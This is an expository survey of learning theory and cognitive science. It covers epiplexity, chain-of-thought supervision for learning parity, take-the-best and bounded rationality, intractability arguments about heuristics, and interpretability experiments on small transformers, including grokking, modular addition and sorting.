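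The output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity. A short program produces it, but a learner with limited time and no key sees only noise. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, can have more epiplexity than its rules suggest. An observer with unlimited time would run the rules, but one with less time does better to learn the patterns that emerge, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid, and how they behave when they meet, so it can learn a larger program than the one that produced its data.

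This changes how Achille and Soatto's limit applies in practice. They show that data from a simple source can share little information with new solutions, but their argument doesn't count the computation needed to derive the consequences of a short program. A real learner has to work out those consequences and benefits from remembering them, so it may gain a lot from experience even in a world with simple laws.

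A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's loss curve during training and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits per token to 2 over a million tokens and then stays level, the area is 500,000 bits. Images with randomly shuffled pixels score almost nothing, because the loss is high but hardly falls. The order of the data also matters. Language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, although the text contains the same information either way.

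Finzi and colleagues report that epiplexity correlates with performance on data from other sources, and that it helps explain why training on text transfers more widely than training on images. They caution that the measure does not guarantee success on any particular task, because a network may extract much structure that is irrelevant to it.

### Learning from worked steps

Showing a learner how a teacher reached each answer can make a hard rule easy to learn. The hidden-subset problem is the standard example. Suppose the secret positions are 1, 2 and 4. After reading each secret position, the teacher writes 1 if the number of ones in the secret positions so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For the input 1011, the working is 1, 1, 0.

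A statistical-query learner on 100 bits may need about 10²⁴ queries if it sees only the final answers. If it also sees the intermediate results, it can find the secret positions one at a time. At each step, it tests each position by checking how often adding that bit to the previous result gives the next one. This works every time for the right position and half the time for the others. There are at most 100 steps, with at most 100 positions to try at each, so the learner needs at most 10,000 checks.

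*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that gradient-based training cannot learn parity efficiently without supervision of the intermediate steps, but that a transformer can learn it efficiently with that supervision. In experiments for *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024), the number of examples that transformers needed grew exponentially without the steps and linearly with them. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable bound for the case where every position counts. It describes as a conjecture the more general claim that a whole family of functions with widely scattered dependencies needs such steps.

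Since Gaussian elimination solves the noiseless problem from final answers alone, these results concern the training method more than the problem. The noisy version is stronger evidence because the best known method that uses only final answers takes about 2^(d/log d) operations for inputs of d bits. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) shows that a learner can solve it efficiently from worked steps, even if the steps contain errors that carry forward. The learner can also use examples from teachers who go through the positions in different orders, without knowing which teacher produced which example.

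The same idea applies to neural networks. Blum and Rivest's three-unit network is NP-hard to fit because the data do not show what the two hidden units should output. If the data included those outputs, a learner could fit each unit separately by linear programming, which is fast.

Long chains of steps need not require more examples. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares training on final answers with training on the full working and asks how the data needed grows with the length of the chain. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, give a simple method that removes the dependence. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules for choosing the next token, with only two possible tokens. To get whole chains right except in a fraction ε of cases, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs on the order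 of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

worked examples, whatever the length of the chains. An earlier method with a similar guarantee was far too slow to use.

Their method, bagging, trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and has them vote on each token. A single predictor that fits all the examples may still err somewhere in a long chain, and for some classes the data it needs grows with the chain's length. But at any step most of the predictors are usually right, even if different ones are wrong at different steps. With δ = 0.05, 19 predictors are enough for chains of 10,000 tokens, and 26 are enough for chains of a million.

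The guarantee assumes that every demonstration is correct and follows the same rule from the class, and that some procedure finds a rule reproducing all the training chains exactly. This can be easy for simple next-token rules, but no known procedure is guaranteed to do it for large neural networks.

### Where the steps come from and how errors spread

Someone also has to supply the steps. People may have written them down for a proof or a program, but the steps behind many human judgements are unknown. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* and *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* describe attempts to reduce the need for supplied steps.

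In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), the network develops its own intermediate steps as it trains on a series of increasingly hard targets. It learns the parity of the first bit (whether the number of 1s is odd or even), then of the first two bits, and so on, and keeps an internal record of each result to use in the next stage. The designer doesn't have to write out the intermediate steps, but does have to know a suitable series of targets, which contains much of the same information. The theoretical analysis also assumes that each stage is learned perfectly before the next begins.

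*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) starts with full written solutions and gradually hides more of each, so the network has to complete more by itself. On a task with a chain of linked odd-or-even problems, this method succeeded where a standard combination of imitation and trial and error failed. The paper also reports a conjecture that a common type of network needs on the order of d^(k−1) training steps to learn a rule with k secret positions among d. For ten positions among 100 bits, that is 10¹⁸ steps. If the conjecture extends to the network of Singhal and colleagues, it would explain why that network did no better than guessing, which the statistical-query bound could not explain.

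Working in steps adds a source of error, because each step builds on the last. If every step is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 1,000 steps is entirely correct only 37% of the time. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) constructs a worst case in which the errors also grow. The learner would answer the last question perfectly if given the correct one, but small errors in earlier steps lead it to the wrong question. If each step doubles the existing error and adds one unit, the error after ten steps is 1,023 units.

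More steps may therefore make an answer worse. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) describes this as "overthinking", in which a model runs a learned procedure for more steps than it saw in training and loses accuracy. Each step may look plausible, but nothing guarantees that the procedure settles on an answer or corrects earlier mistakes. The bound of Altabaa and colleagues does not apply here, because it covers only chains of the same length as those in the training data.

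## Studies of human judgement and the case for simple rules

People are the usual evidence that learning can be both broad and fast. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a 30-year-old has lived for less than a billion seconds. In that time the brain may have learned two languages, long division, driving and a trade. Psychologists disagree about how people manage this with so little computation, but many start from the idea that people rarely look for the best possible answer.

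### Bounded rationality and satisficing

In classical economics, a rational person considers every possible outcome, weighs its value by its probability and picks the action with the highest expected value. In the 1950s the American social scientist Herbert Simon objected that real people lack the time and information to do this. He proposed bounded rationality, which means judging a way of deciding by how well it works for someone with limited time and computing power. Simon thought human weakness was only part of the problem. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) point out in *Homo Heuristicus* that chess has a best line of play, but neither a grandmaster nor a computer can find it because the search is intractable.

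Simon's best-known method is satisficing, which means setting a standard in advance and taking the first option that meets it. Suppose a buyer scores houses from 0 to 100 and every score is equally likely. A buyer who takes the first house above 90 will view ten houses on average, and the chosen house will score 95 on average. Viewing 1,000 houses and choosing the best would raise that average to 99.9 but require a hundred times as many viewings.

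Some rules that need little computation lose no accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe experiments in which players used simple rules to catch a ball, although the biologist Richard Dawkins had written that a person catching a ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations. Once the ball is high in the air, a player can fix his eyes on it and run so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. This keeps the ball's height in a fixed ratio to its horizontal distance from him, so when the height reaches zero, the distance does too. Psychologists call this the gaze heuristic, but it is closer to a mathematical shortcut, since it is exact for anyone who can run fast enough to hold the angle.

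### Take-the-best

Most of the evidence for simple rules concerns choices between two options. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed a heuristic for these in 1996, which they named take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person using it follows these steps, as Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, set them out:

1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose that one. If you recognise neither, guess.
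2. If you recognise both, check the most reliable cue, such as whether a city has a top-league football team.
3. If one city has the feature and the other does not, stop and choose the city that has it.
4. Otherwise go on to the next most reliable cue, and guess if none are left.

A cue's reliability, or validity, comes from past cases. Among the pairs of cities that differ on the cue, it is the share in which the city with the feature was the larger one:

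validity = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

Suppose that a person knows the sizes of five cities:

| City, largest first | National capital | Football team | University | Exhibition centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | no | yes | yes | no |
| C | no | no | yes | no |
| D | no | yes | no | yes |
| E | no | no | yes | no |
| Validity | 4/4 = 100% | 5/6 = 83% | 3/4 = 75% | 4/6 = 67% |

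The football cue separates six pairs and is wrong only about C and D. The person then compares two new cities. Neither is a capital, so the capital cue does not help. Only one has a football team, so the person chooses it and stops. The other city has a university and an exhibition centre, but the person never checks. Someone who counted all the cues equally would have chosen the city without the team, by two cues to one.

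### The comparison on 20 data sets

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the heuristic on 20 real data sets. The tasks included predicting house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and the drop-out rates of Chicago high schools. The sets had 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The researchers trained every method on half the objects and tested it on the other half.

One rival was multiple regression, a standard statistical method that calculates the set of weights for all the cues that best fits the training data. Another was tallying, which counts the cues for and against each option and treats them as equally important. A third method, Minimalist, works like take-the-best but checks the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages:

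| Method | Cues used | Correct on training data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the training data best, but its accuracy fell by nine points on new data, while take-the-best's fell by four. Gigerenzer and Brighton asked experienced decision theorists to predict the result, and all of them expected regression to do better, usually by five to ten points.

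Take-the-best beat regression by only three points, and the test put regression at a disadvantage. In a data set on homelessness in American cities, for example, the experimenters had reduced five of the six cues to whether a city was above or below the median, which removed detail that regression could have used. Gigerenzer and colleagues also report that a Bayesian network, a model that estimates how the cues depend on one another, beat take-the-best on the same problems by at most about three points, but needed days of computing time.

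Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger competing methods on the city task, including a neural network. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the training data covered up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind with more. Henry Brighton then noticed that their test included the training cities, which rewards memorising. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best beat the others at every sample size.

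All of these data sets were tiny by the standards of machine learning. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) lists larger cases, including one in which a simple rule based on the most recent figures outperformed a model with 45 variables drawn from 50 million Google search queries. It also cites a comparison of 61 forecasting methods on 100,000 data sets. The organisers concluded that combining simple statistics with machine learning might work best.

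### Why a cruder rule can predict better

Statisticians explain such results by splitting a method's expected error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Training the same method on many samples from one source produces a set of rules. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average of these rules. Variance measures how much the rules differ from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

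Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted increasingly flexible curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London. More flexible curves fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, predicted the other days best. They then invented a place whose true temperature pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. A curve of degree 2 predicted temperatures there better than a curve of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true pattern, because the degree-10 curve also fitted the noise in the sample.

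A crude rule's advantage depends on how much data the learner has. Suppose that a crude rule has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 20/n after n examples, and that a flexible rule has no bias and a variance of 100/n. If we ignore noise, the crude rule's expected squared error after 10 examples is 6 and the flexible rule's is 10. The two errors are equal after 20 examples. After 100, the crude rule's error is 4.2 and the flexible rule's is 1.

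Take-the-best keeps its variance low by ignoring how the cues depend on one another. Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this on 83 German cities with nine cues, which can be ordered in 362,880 ways. The order that worked best on the training cities took longer to find than the simple order by validity, and it did worse on new cities.

Simple rules also fail under predictable conditions. If each cue matters more than all the later ones together, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, no weighted sum of cues can beat take-the-best. Only 4 of the 20 data sets had this pattern. If there are many weak cues of similar value, the others can easily outweigh the best one, and tallying or regression has the advantage. Even a favourable pattern doesn't guarantee that take-the-best will predict best, because the learner still has to estimate the right order of cues from limited data. In one artificial environment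 where take-the-best had no bias, Gigerenzer and Brighton found that a version of it that allowed for dependencies between the cues had lower variance and predicted better.

Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that a mind has to give up general-purpose learning and rely on specialised heuristics. Their argument shows that a learner with few examples needs a strong inductive bias, but not that the bias has to stay fixed. A general learner can test a crude rule and a flexible one on held-back data and switch once the flexible one predicts better. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) presents a smoother version of this idea, a form of regression that pulls its weights towards those of tallying or take-the-best.

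People also seem to switch between rules. Rieskamp and Otto asked participants to act as bank consultants and judge which of two companies was more creditworthy, using six cues. After 24 pairs without feedback, one group received feedback that agreed with take-the-best about 90% of the time, while the other received feedback that agreed equally often with a weighted sum of all the cues. Choices consistent with take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second, so participants must have had some process more general than any single heuristic for selecting among them.

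### The toolbox, the best program and the best use of effort

Gigerenzer's own theory is that the mind holds an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, each suited to certain environments. The theory covers which rules people use and where those rules succeed, but it has no standard for the best rule a person could have used.

Bounded optimality supplies such a standard. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that designers should look for the best program for a given machine instead of the best action in each situation. For a machine M, the best program is

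l_opt = arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

where V is the average score that program l earns on M in the environments E. A program that always finds the perfect chess move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long scores badly, because it loses on time.

The best program need not use the most accurate method. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures, of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is always 10 seconds, the slowest procedure is best. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within the 10 seconds, running only the slowest procedure gives an average quality of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because it finishes in time 30% of the time. Running only the 5-second procedure gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

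A best program always exists, since a machine can hold only a finite number of programs, but it is hard to find. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory. The number of programs that would fit in it has about 20 million digits.

Resource-rational analysis applies the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a person in a given situation as the one with the highest value of

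expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

Satisficing can be the best strategy by this measure. If each viewing is as bad for the house buyer as losing half a point of quality, ten viewings take away 5 points and the net result is 95 − 5 = 90. No other standard gives a higher net result. Raising the standard to 99 would increase the average score to 99.5 but require 100 viewings, for a net result of 49.5.

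Experiments on speed and accuracy test the theory more directly. Participants watch a cloud of moving dots, decide whether more of them are moving left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as they can. In the standard model, a person keeps a running total of how far the evidence for one side leads the other, and answers when the lead reaches a threshold. If each piece of evidence is right 60% of the time, waiting for a lead of three gives 77% accuracy after about 8 pieces, while waiting for a lead of six gives 92% accuracy after about 25 pieces.

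Researchers have worked out how much evidence people should gather before answering to earn the most points per second. According to Lieder and Griffiths, people gather more than this. That contradicts the common claim that people think too little, but it also means they do not use their time optimally. Lieder and Griffiths consider it too early to know how resource-rational people are, and present the theory mainly as a method for building models. When a model's predictions fail, the researcher can revise the assumed mental effort and try again. This can improve the model, but it also makes the general theory hard to refute.

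Recent work automates part of the search for theories. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) uses take-the-best, tallying and a weighted sum as baseline theories of human choice, and adds random errors to each because people are inconsistent. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) also starts from simple heuristics, written as short programs.

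### Whether heuristics remove the hard problem

In each of these theories, individual decisions take little computation, but something still has to find the right heuristics and match them to situations. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2012) argues that heuristics cannot explain how people solve an intractable problem. A fast heuristic must give wrong answers in infinitely many cases, so it solves a different problem from the one the psychologist set out to explain.

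The same argument applies to a toolbox of heuristics. Suppose it contains 100 fast heuristics, and in every case at least one gives the right answer. Running them all takes only about 100 times as long as running one, but it produces up to 100 different answers. On the usual assumption about NP, no fast method can always pick the right answer, because the toolbox and that method together would solve the intractable problem quickly.

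Accepting a "good enough" answer makes a problem easier only sometimes. In satisfiability, a condition of the form "A or B or C" fails only when all three parts are false, so random true-or-false values meet 87.5% of such conditions on average. A person with a low standard can therefore finish at once, but with a standard of 100%, the problem is as hard as before. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018) argue that claiming people only behave as if they did the calculation does not avoid intractability either. They find that the claim fails to do so under each of five plausible readings of "as if".

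Lieder and Griffiths reply that people seldom have to find a good heuristic on the spot, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already done so. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, object that this only shifts the problem to those processes. In their formal model, evolution has to find a mind that chooses well enough, on average, across a given set of situations. They prove that this task is NP-hard if the mind must be a toolbox of heuristics, a set of specialised modules or a resource-rational system. Evolving a classical maximiser is easier, because a short program can describe an exhaustive search, but a mind that ran this search would take far too long to act.

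The proofs have the same limitation as the Ingenia theorem. They show that no method can succeed quickly for every possible set of situations and rewards, whereas evolution had to cope only with those on Earth. Rich and colleagues accept that the world may be "friendly" in this sense, but do not count that as an explanation until someone identifies what makes it friendly. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham likewise argue that psychologists who say heuristics work on all the inputs that matter must specify those inputs and prove that a fast method handles them. If they can, the problem people face was never intractable, and the heuristic solves it exactly.

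Under the tractable cognition thesis, which van Rooij (2003) sets out in *Tractable cognition* as a limit on theories of the mind, a mental ability must be computable with realistic resources. In the usual version, this means computable in polynomial time. Van Rooij prefers a looser version, which allows the time to grow exponentially with some feature of the input as long as that feature stays small in practice. For example, if k is that feature and n is the size of the input, a method that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs only about a million when k is 10 and n is 1,000. *Tractability and the computational mind* describes several abilities that fit only the looser version, and a case of social reasoning in which the difficulty people experience does not match the computational difficulty.

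### The brain as an existence proof

Many people conclude that fast general learners must exist, because brains are physical machines that learn many kinds of task within a lifetime. This does show that broad learning is physically possible in a practical amount of time. It is weaker evidence about how that time grows with the size of the problem, because human brains are all roughly the same size and deal with problems of limited size. Van Rooij (2015), in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*, calculates that a method taking 2ⁿ steps, at 1,000 steps a second, needs 12 days for n = 30 and 35,000 years for n = 50. It needs only a second for n = 10, so a brain could use such a method on small problems without anyone noticing how fast the time grows.

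Counting only a lifetime also understates the computation behind human learning, because billions of years of evolution shaped what a child finds easy to learn. The human genome has about 3 billion letters worth two bits each, so it can pass on at most 750 megabytes. Even a tiny part of that could make an enormous difference, since by Achille and Soatto's equation each useful bit can halve the search time. A newborn brain is therefore poor evidence that a learner without a helpful inductive bias could do as well. Engineers can supply some of that bias themselves or draw on human writing, so they need not repeat all of evolution's search, but nobody knows how much of it these sources replace.

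Human learning is uneven, too. Small children pick up speech without lessons, while most people need years of teaching to learn algebra. Nobody could find a hidden subset of 100 bits just by looking at examples. A person with pen and paper could do it by Gaussian elimination, which would take about 12 days without sleep at one step a second, but only after someone else had discovered the method and taught it. Much of a person's apparent generality comes from methods that society has collected over thousands of years. People still learn chess and programming, which evolution never required, so they are evidence for a learner much broader than any toolbox of fixed rules would suggest, though not for a universal one.

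A program can exist without a learner being able to find it from data, as the failure of neural networks on the hidden-subset problem showed. A program that learns as people do could be just as hard to find, although the Ingenia theorem does not prove that it is. Even then, engineers might produce such a program without copying examples of human behaviour, as evolution did.

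## Experiments on small networks: rules, shortcuts and heuristics

With a small neural network, researchers can come close to reading off the rule behind a judgement, which is impossible with a person. They pick a task whose correct rule they already know, train the network on examples, and then test it on unusual inputs or analyse its weights to find out what it learned. Most of these experiments use transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers, so it is not obvious how a transformer could carry out a procedure with more steps than the network has layers.

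### Long procedures in few layers

A finite-state machine reads symbols one at a time and is in one of a fixed number of states. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state. For example, a machine that tracks whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s has two states and switches between them at every 1. Running such a machine step by step takes T steps for T symbols. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer with on the order of log T layers can reproduce any finite-state machine exactly on T symbols.

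The even-or-odd count shows how this works. Take the eight bits 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0, and write 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. The network combines neighbours in pairs:

| Level | Sums | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1+0, 1+1, 0+1, 0+0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1+0, 1+0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1+1 | 0 |

The result is "even", which is correct because there are four ones. The sums on each level can run at the same time, so eight bits take three rounds instead of seven, and 1,024 bits take ten instead of 1,023. The tree for eight bits still contains seven sums, so it shortens the time without reducing the amount of computation. This suits hardware that does thousands of operations at once.

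The same tree works for any machine if the network combines tables of moves instead of states. Suppose a piece stands on one of three squares in a row, and each symbol moves it one square left or right unless it is already at that end of the row. "Left, then right" takes square 1 to 2, square 2 to 2 and square 3 to 3. The network can compute this table without the piece's position, and then merge it with the table for the next two moves.

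Many machines need even fewer layers. One layer can count all the ones in its input at once and then look up whether the total is odd. Liu and colleagues proved that for a large family of machines, the number of layers needed does not grow with T. Their proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, an algebraic result that breaks machines down into counters and memory cells. The width of the networks in this proof grows exponentially or faster with the number of states. The family excludes some machines, such as one that tracks the order of five cups while someone swaps them. No transformer of reasonable width and fixed depth can do that for long inputs unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

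These theorems concern what a transformer can represent. To test what transformers learn in training, Liu and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, including the one for the five cups, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences. No network was trained on more than a million sequences, far too few to memorise the task. The networks had to give the machine's state after every symbol, so their training included the kind of intermediate results that make a hidden parity learnable. Training was unstable, though, and accuracy sometimes fell after rising.

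The trained versions were also brittle. On the even-or-odd task, half the bits in training were ones, and accuracy fell as the share of ones moved away from half. Liu and colleagues suspected that the networks counted the ones and then looked up whether the count was odd, and confirmed that errors were more common at counts that were rare in training. A string of 100 random bits has 75 or more ones only about once in 3.5 million draws. A network trained on a million such strings has therefore probably had no example from which to learn that 80 is even.

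Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than 100 bits. An LSTM, which reads one symbol at a time, made no errors in any of these tests. Transformers matched it once the experimenters trained them to write out each state and to attend mainly to recent text, but a network that works this way needs T steps again. Counting and then checking for oddness is an exact mathematical shortcut, but the trained networks had learned only part of the table it relies on, so they had a heuristic that worked for common counts.

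### Addition as rotation

Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and a network that has seen some of the sums has to fill in the others. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a small transformer that had learned to do this and found that it treated addition as rotation around a circle. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets out the method as follows:

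1. Turn each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and store the angle's sine and cosine. The network does this for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. Combine the angles of the two inputs with the school identity cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and its counterpart for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, calculate cos(w(a + b − c)), add up the five results, and choose the c with the highest total.

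For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. As *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) points out, the angle is then a whole number of turns and its cosine is exactly 1, so the total is 5. No other answer can reach 5. With a single value of k, some wrong answers would nearly tie with the right one. For example, with k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. With all five values, that answer totals only about 1.4, so small errors in the network's arithmetic don't change the result.

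The network learned an exact rule by gradient descent without being given any trigonometry, which is strong evidence against the idea that such networks can only accumulate rough heuristics. However, the rule covers only the 113 numbers for which the network has learned angles, and a network could not apply it to 114 without further training. It is also not the only solution. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes work by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, who found that some transformers use this method, which they named the "Clock", while others use a less familiar one, the "Pizza".

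### Grokking

Networks often learn such rules late. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small tasks of this kind and found that some fitted all their training examples long before they could do better than chance on new ones. After much more training, the same networks got the new ones right too, a delayed jump the researchers named "grokking". The fewer training examples the networks had, the more training this took.

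The change inside the network is more gradual. Because Nanda and colleagues knew what the trigonometric method looked like, they could measure its strength separately from the strength of the memorised answers. They found that the network memorises its training data, then builds up the trigonometric method, and finally removes the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumps only during the removal, so it doesn't show the earlier period when the method was forming. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which replicates the result, describes the memorised answers as noise that hampers the general method until they are removed.

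Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay before grokking to the overall size of the network's weights. Training error is low for any weights above a certain size, but test error is low only within a middle range of sizes. A network whose weights are too large can therefore fit its examples well before it generalises. Using this account, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, where it is unusual, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Grokking depends heavily on the training setup, and experimenters can avoid it.

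A network can also go from generalising to memorising. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to predict sequences from a set of random processes, each of which moved among ten states with fixed transition probabilities. The network could identify the process and use its stored probabilities, or it could estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for processes that weren't in the training data.

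When the training data contained few processes, the network memorised them. With very many, it learned to estimate and appeared to keep doing so however long training continued. With an intermediate number, it learned to estimate but later switched to memorising. Recognising a known process takes less evidence than estimating a new one, so memorising gave better predictions on the training data and training favoured it. Whether the finished network has the general rule can therefore depend on how varied the data is and when training stops.

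### Two ways to sort

Two networks may also learn different rules from identical data. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. They varied the networks' random starting weights but kept the order of the training data the same. All the networks learned to sort lists of 16 perfectly.

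The experimenters then switched off the second attention layer, the part of the second layer that gathers information from elsewhere in the list. Some networks, which Gatmiry and colleagues call single-stage, still sorted perfectly. The rest, which they call two-stage, almost never did. On lists longer than 16, two-stage networks trained on the numbers 1 to 256 remained almost perfect at every length up to 256, while single-stage networks failed.

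This is an example of length generalisation. Researchers often use it to test whether a network has learned a real rule, because a correct sorting procedure works on lists of any length. A transformer that labels each position with its number can fail the test because it was not trained on the later labels. Gatmiry and colleagues left these labels out, so the single-stage networks must have failed for another reason.

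They trace it to the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list. If a list contains K different numbers chosen at random from 1 to N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and the share of gaps that equal 1 is K/N. For N = 256:

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Gaps equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

Runs of consecutive numbers become common even faster as the list grows. The chance that a given number is followed by the next three whole numbers is about 1 in 6,000 in a list of 16 and about 1 in 8 in a list of 128.

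At each output step, a single-stage network attends to several numbers somewhat larger than the last one it wrote, and its later parts choose among them. It attends to an average of 3.6 numbers on lists of 16 and 8.7 on lists eight times as long, where the choice becomes too hard. In a two-stage network, the first attention layer attends to only 1.5 numbers at the training length and 3.1 at eight times that length. That layer handles most of the small gaps, and the second handles the large ones.

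For gaps of ordinary size, the first layer also seems to narrow the search by giving the second layer an upper limit for the next number. When the experimenters forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number, the second layer usually focused somewhere between the last number written and the chosen one. This is good evidence that the layers cooperate, although Gatmiry and colleagues present the upper limit as a hypothesis.

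High test accuracy did not distinguish the two-stage networks from the single-stage ones, but a list of 32 consecutive numbers did. Such a list would appear in random training data about once in 10³⁹ lists. Among networks trained on lists of 32, the two-stage ones sorted it perfectly, while the single-stage ones got 89% of the positions right.

A small change in the scale of the starting weights could decide whether a network became two-stage. When both layers started at the same scale, 26% of networks did. That share rose to 100% when the experimenters made the second layer's starting weights 30% larger, and fell to zero when they instead made the first layer's 20% larger. A plausible reason is that the layer with larger weights develops useful structure sooner. If the first layer can already do the task, training does little to develop structure in the second.

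### Whether simpler solutions generalise better

In the sorting experiment, the solution that used more of the network generalised better, although many researchers expect simple solutions to do so. Gatmiry and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to find the smallest number in a list, with repeated numbers allowed, and the pattern reversed, with single-stage networks doing better on longer lists.

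The reason is again that some rare inputs become common. Longer lists contain more numbers close to the minimum, and two-stage networks handle those inputs badly. Single-stage networks have more trouble with duplicates. If a list contains n copies of the second-smallest number and one copy of the smallest, the smallest needs a score at least ln n higher to get most of the attention. The extra layer may help with duplicates, but near-ties mattered more on long lists.

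"Simple" here means using fewer attention layers, not having a shorter description. The failure of single-stage sorting also depended on a tight limit on the number of attention heads. When the experimenters gave each layer two heads, which can attend to different parts of the list, every network was single-stage and sorted longer lists. The experiments therefore refute the belief that simpler solutions always generalize better, but they don't show that complexity is an advantage.

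Yang and colleagues explain why preferring short rules can lead a learner to the wrong one. Suppose the intended rule accepts any block of zeros followed by an equally long block of ones, and the training data contain every string of up to four bits, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings fits all the data and may be shorter than one that compares the lengths of the blocks, but it rejects 000111.

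In experiments on nested arithmetic, a network that read only the current subproblem, called a recursive model, handled long expressions far better than the ordinary network. In add(square(double(2)), 1), where each step keeps only the last digit, double(2) gives 4, square(4) gives 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The recursive model solves double(2) in a separate context and passes back only the 4. Its success does not show which rule the ordinary network had learned.

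Yang and colleagues planted superficial cues in the training data of an ordinary network and a recursive model. In one data set, a value returned by a deeply nested subproblem always equalled the final answer during training. Both networks scored 100% on new cases with the same cue. When the value no longer matched the answer, the ordinary network was right 7% of the time and copied the planted value 93% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to the value, scored 87%. In another data set, the cue was whether the answer appeared at an odd or even position in the text. Without this cue, the ordinary network scored 10% and the recursive model almost 100%.

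They also prove that such failures must sometimes occur. Suppose a rule that reads everything fits the training data and is shorter than any rule that fits the data by reading only the current subproblem. Then the shorter rule must answer some subproblem in the training data correctly in its original surroundings but incorrectly on its own. Otherwise it would also fit the data when it read only the subproblem, which contradicts the assumption that every rule that does so is longer.

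An ordinary transformer with only slightly more layers can imitate the recursive model, so it can represent the right rule. Hiding the surroundings is an inductive bias that excludes the wrong rules. The recursive model's accuracy still fell to 76% on expressions whose working was more than five times the training limit, because some of the subproblems were themselves longer than any in training.

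### Rules missing from the training data

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) addresses a common criticism of language models, that they only interpolate, meaning that they predict new cases from their similarity to old ones. Gray built a task on which similarity gives the wrong answer. Each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value is 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones. Gray hid the outcome of one of the eight possible three-cell patterns from the training signal wherever that pattern occurred.

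Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, whose outcome is 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell, 110, 101 and 011, all lead to 0. Of the seven visible patterns, four lead to 0 and three to 1. Gray proves that nearest-neighbour voting and several more sophisticated similarity methods all fail here.

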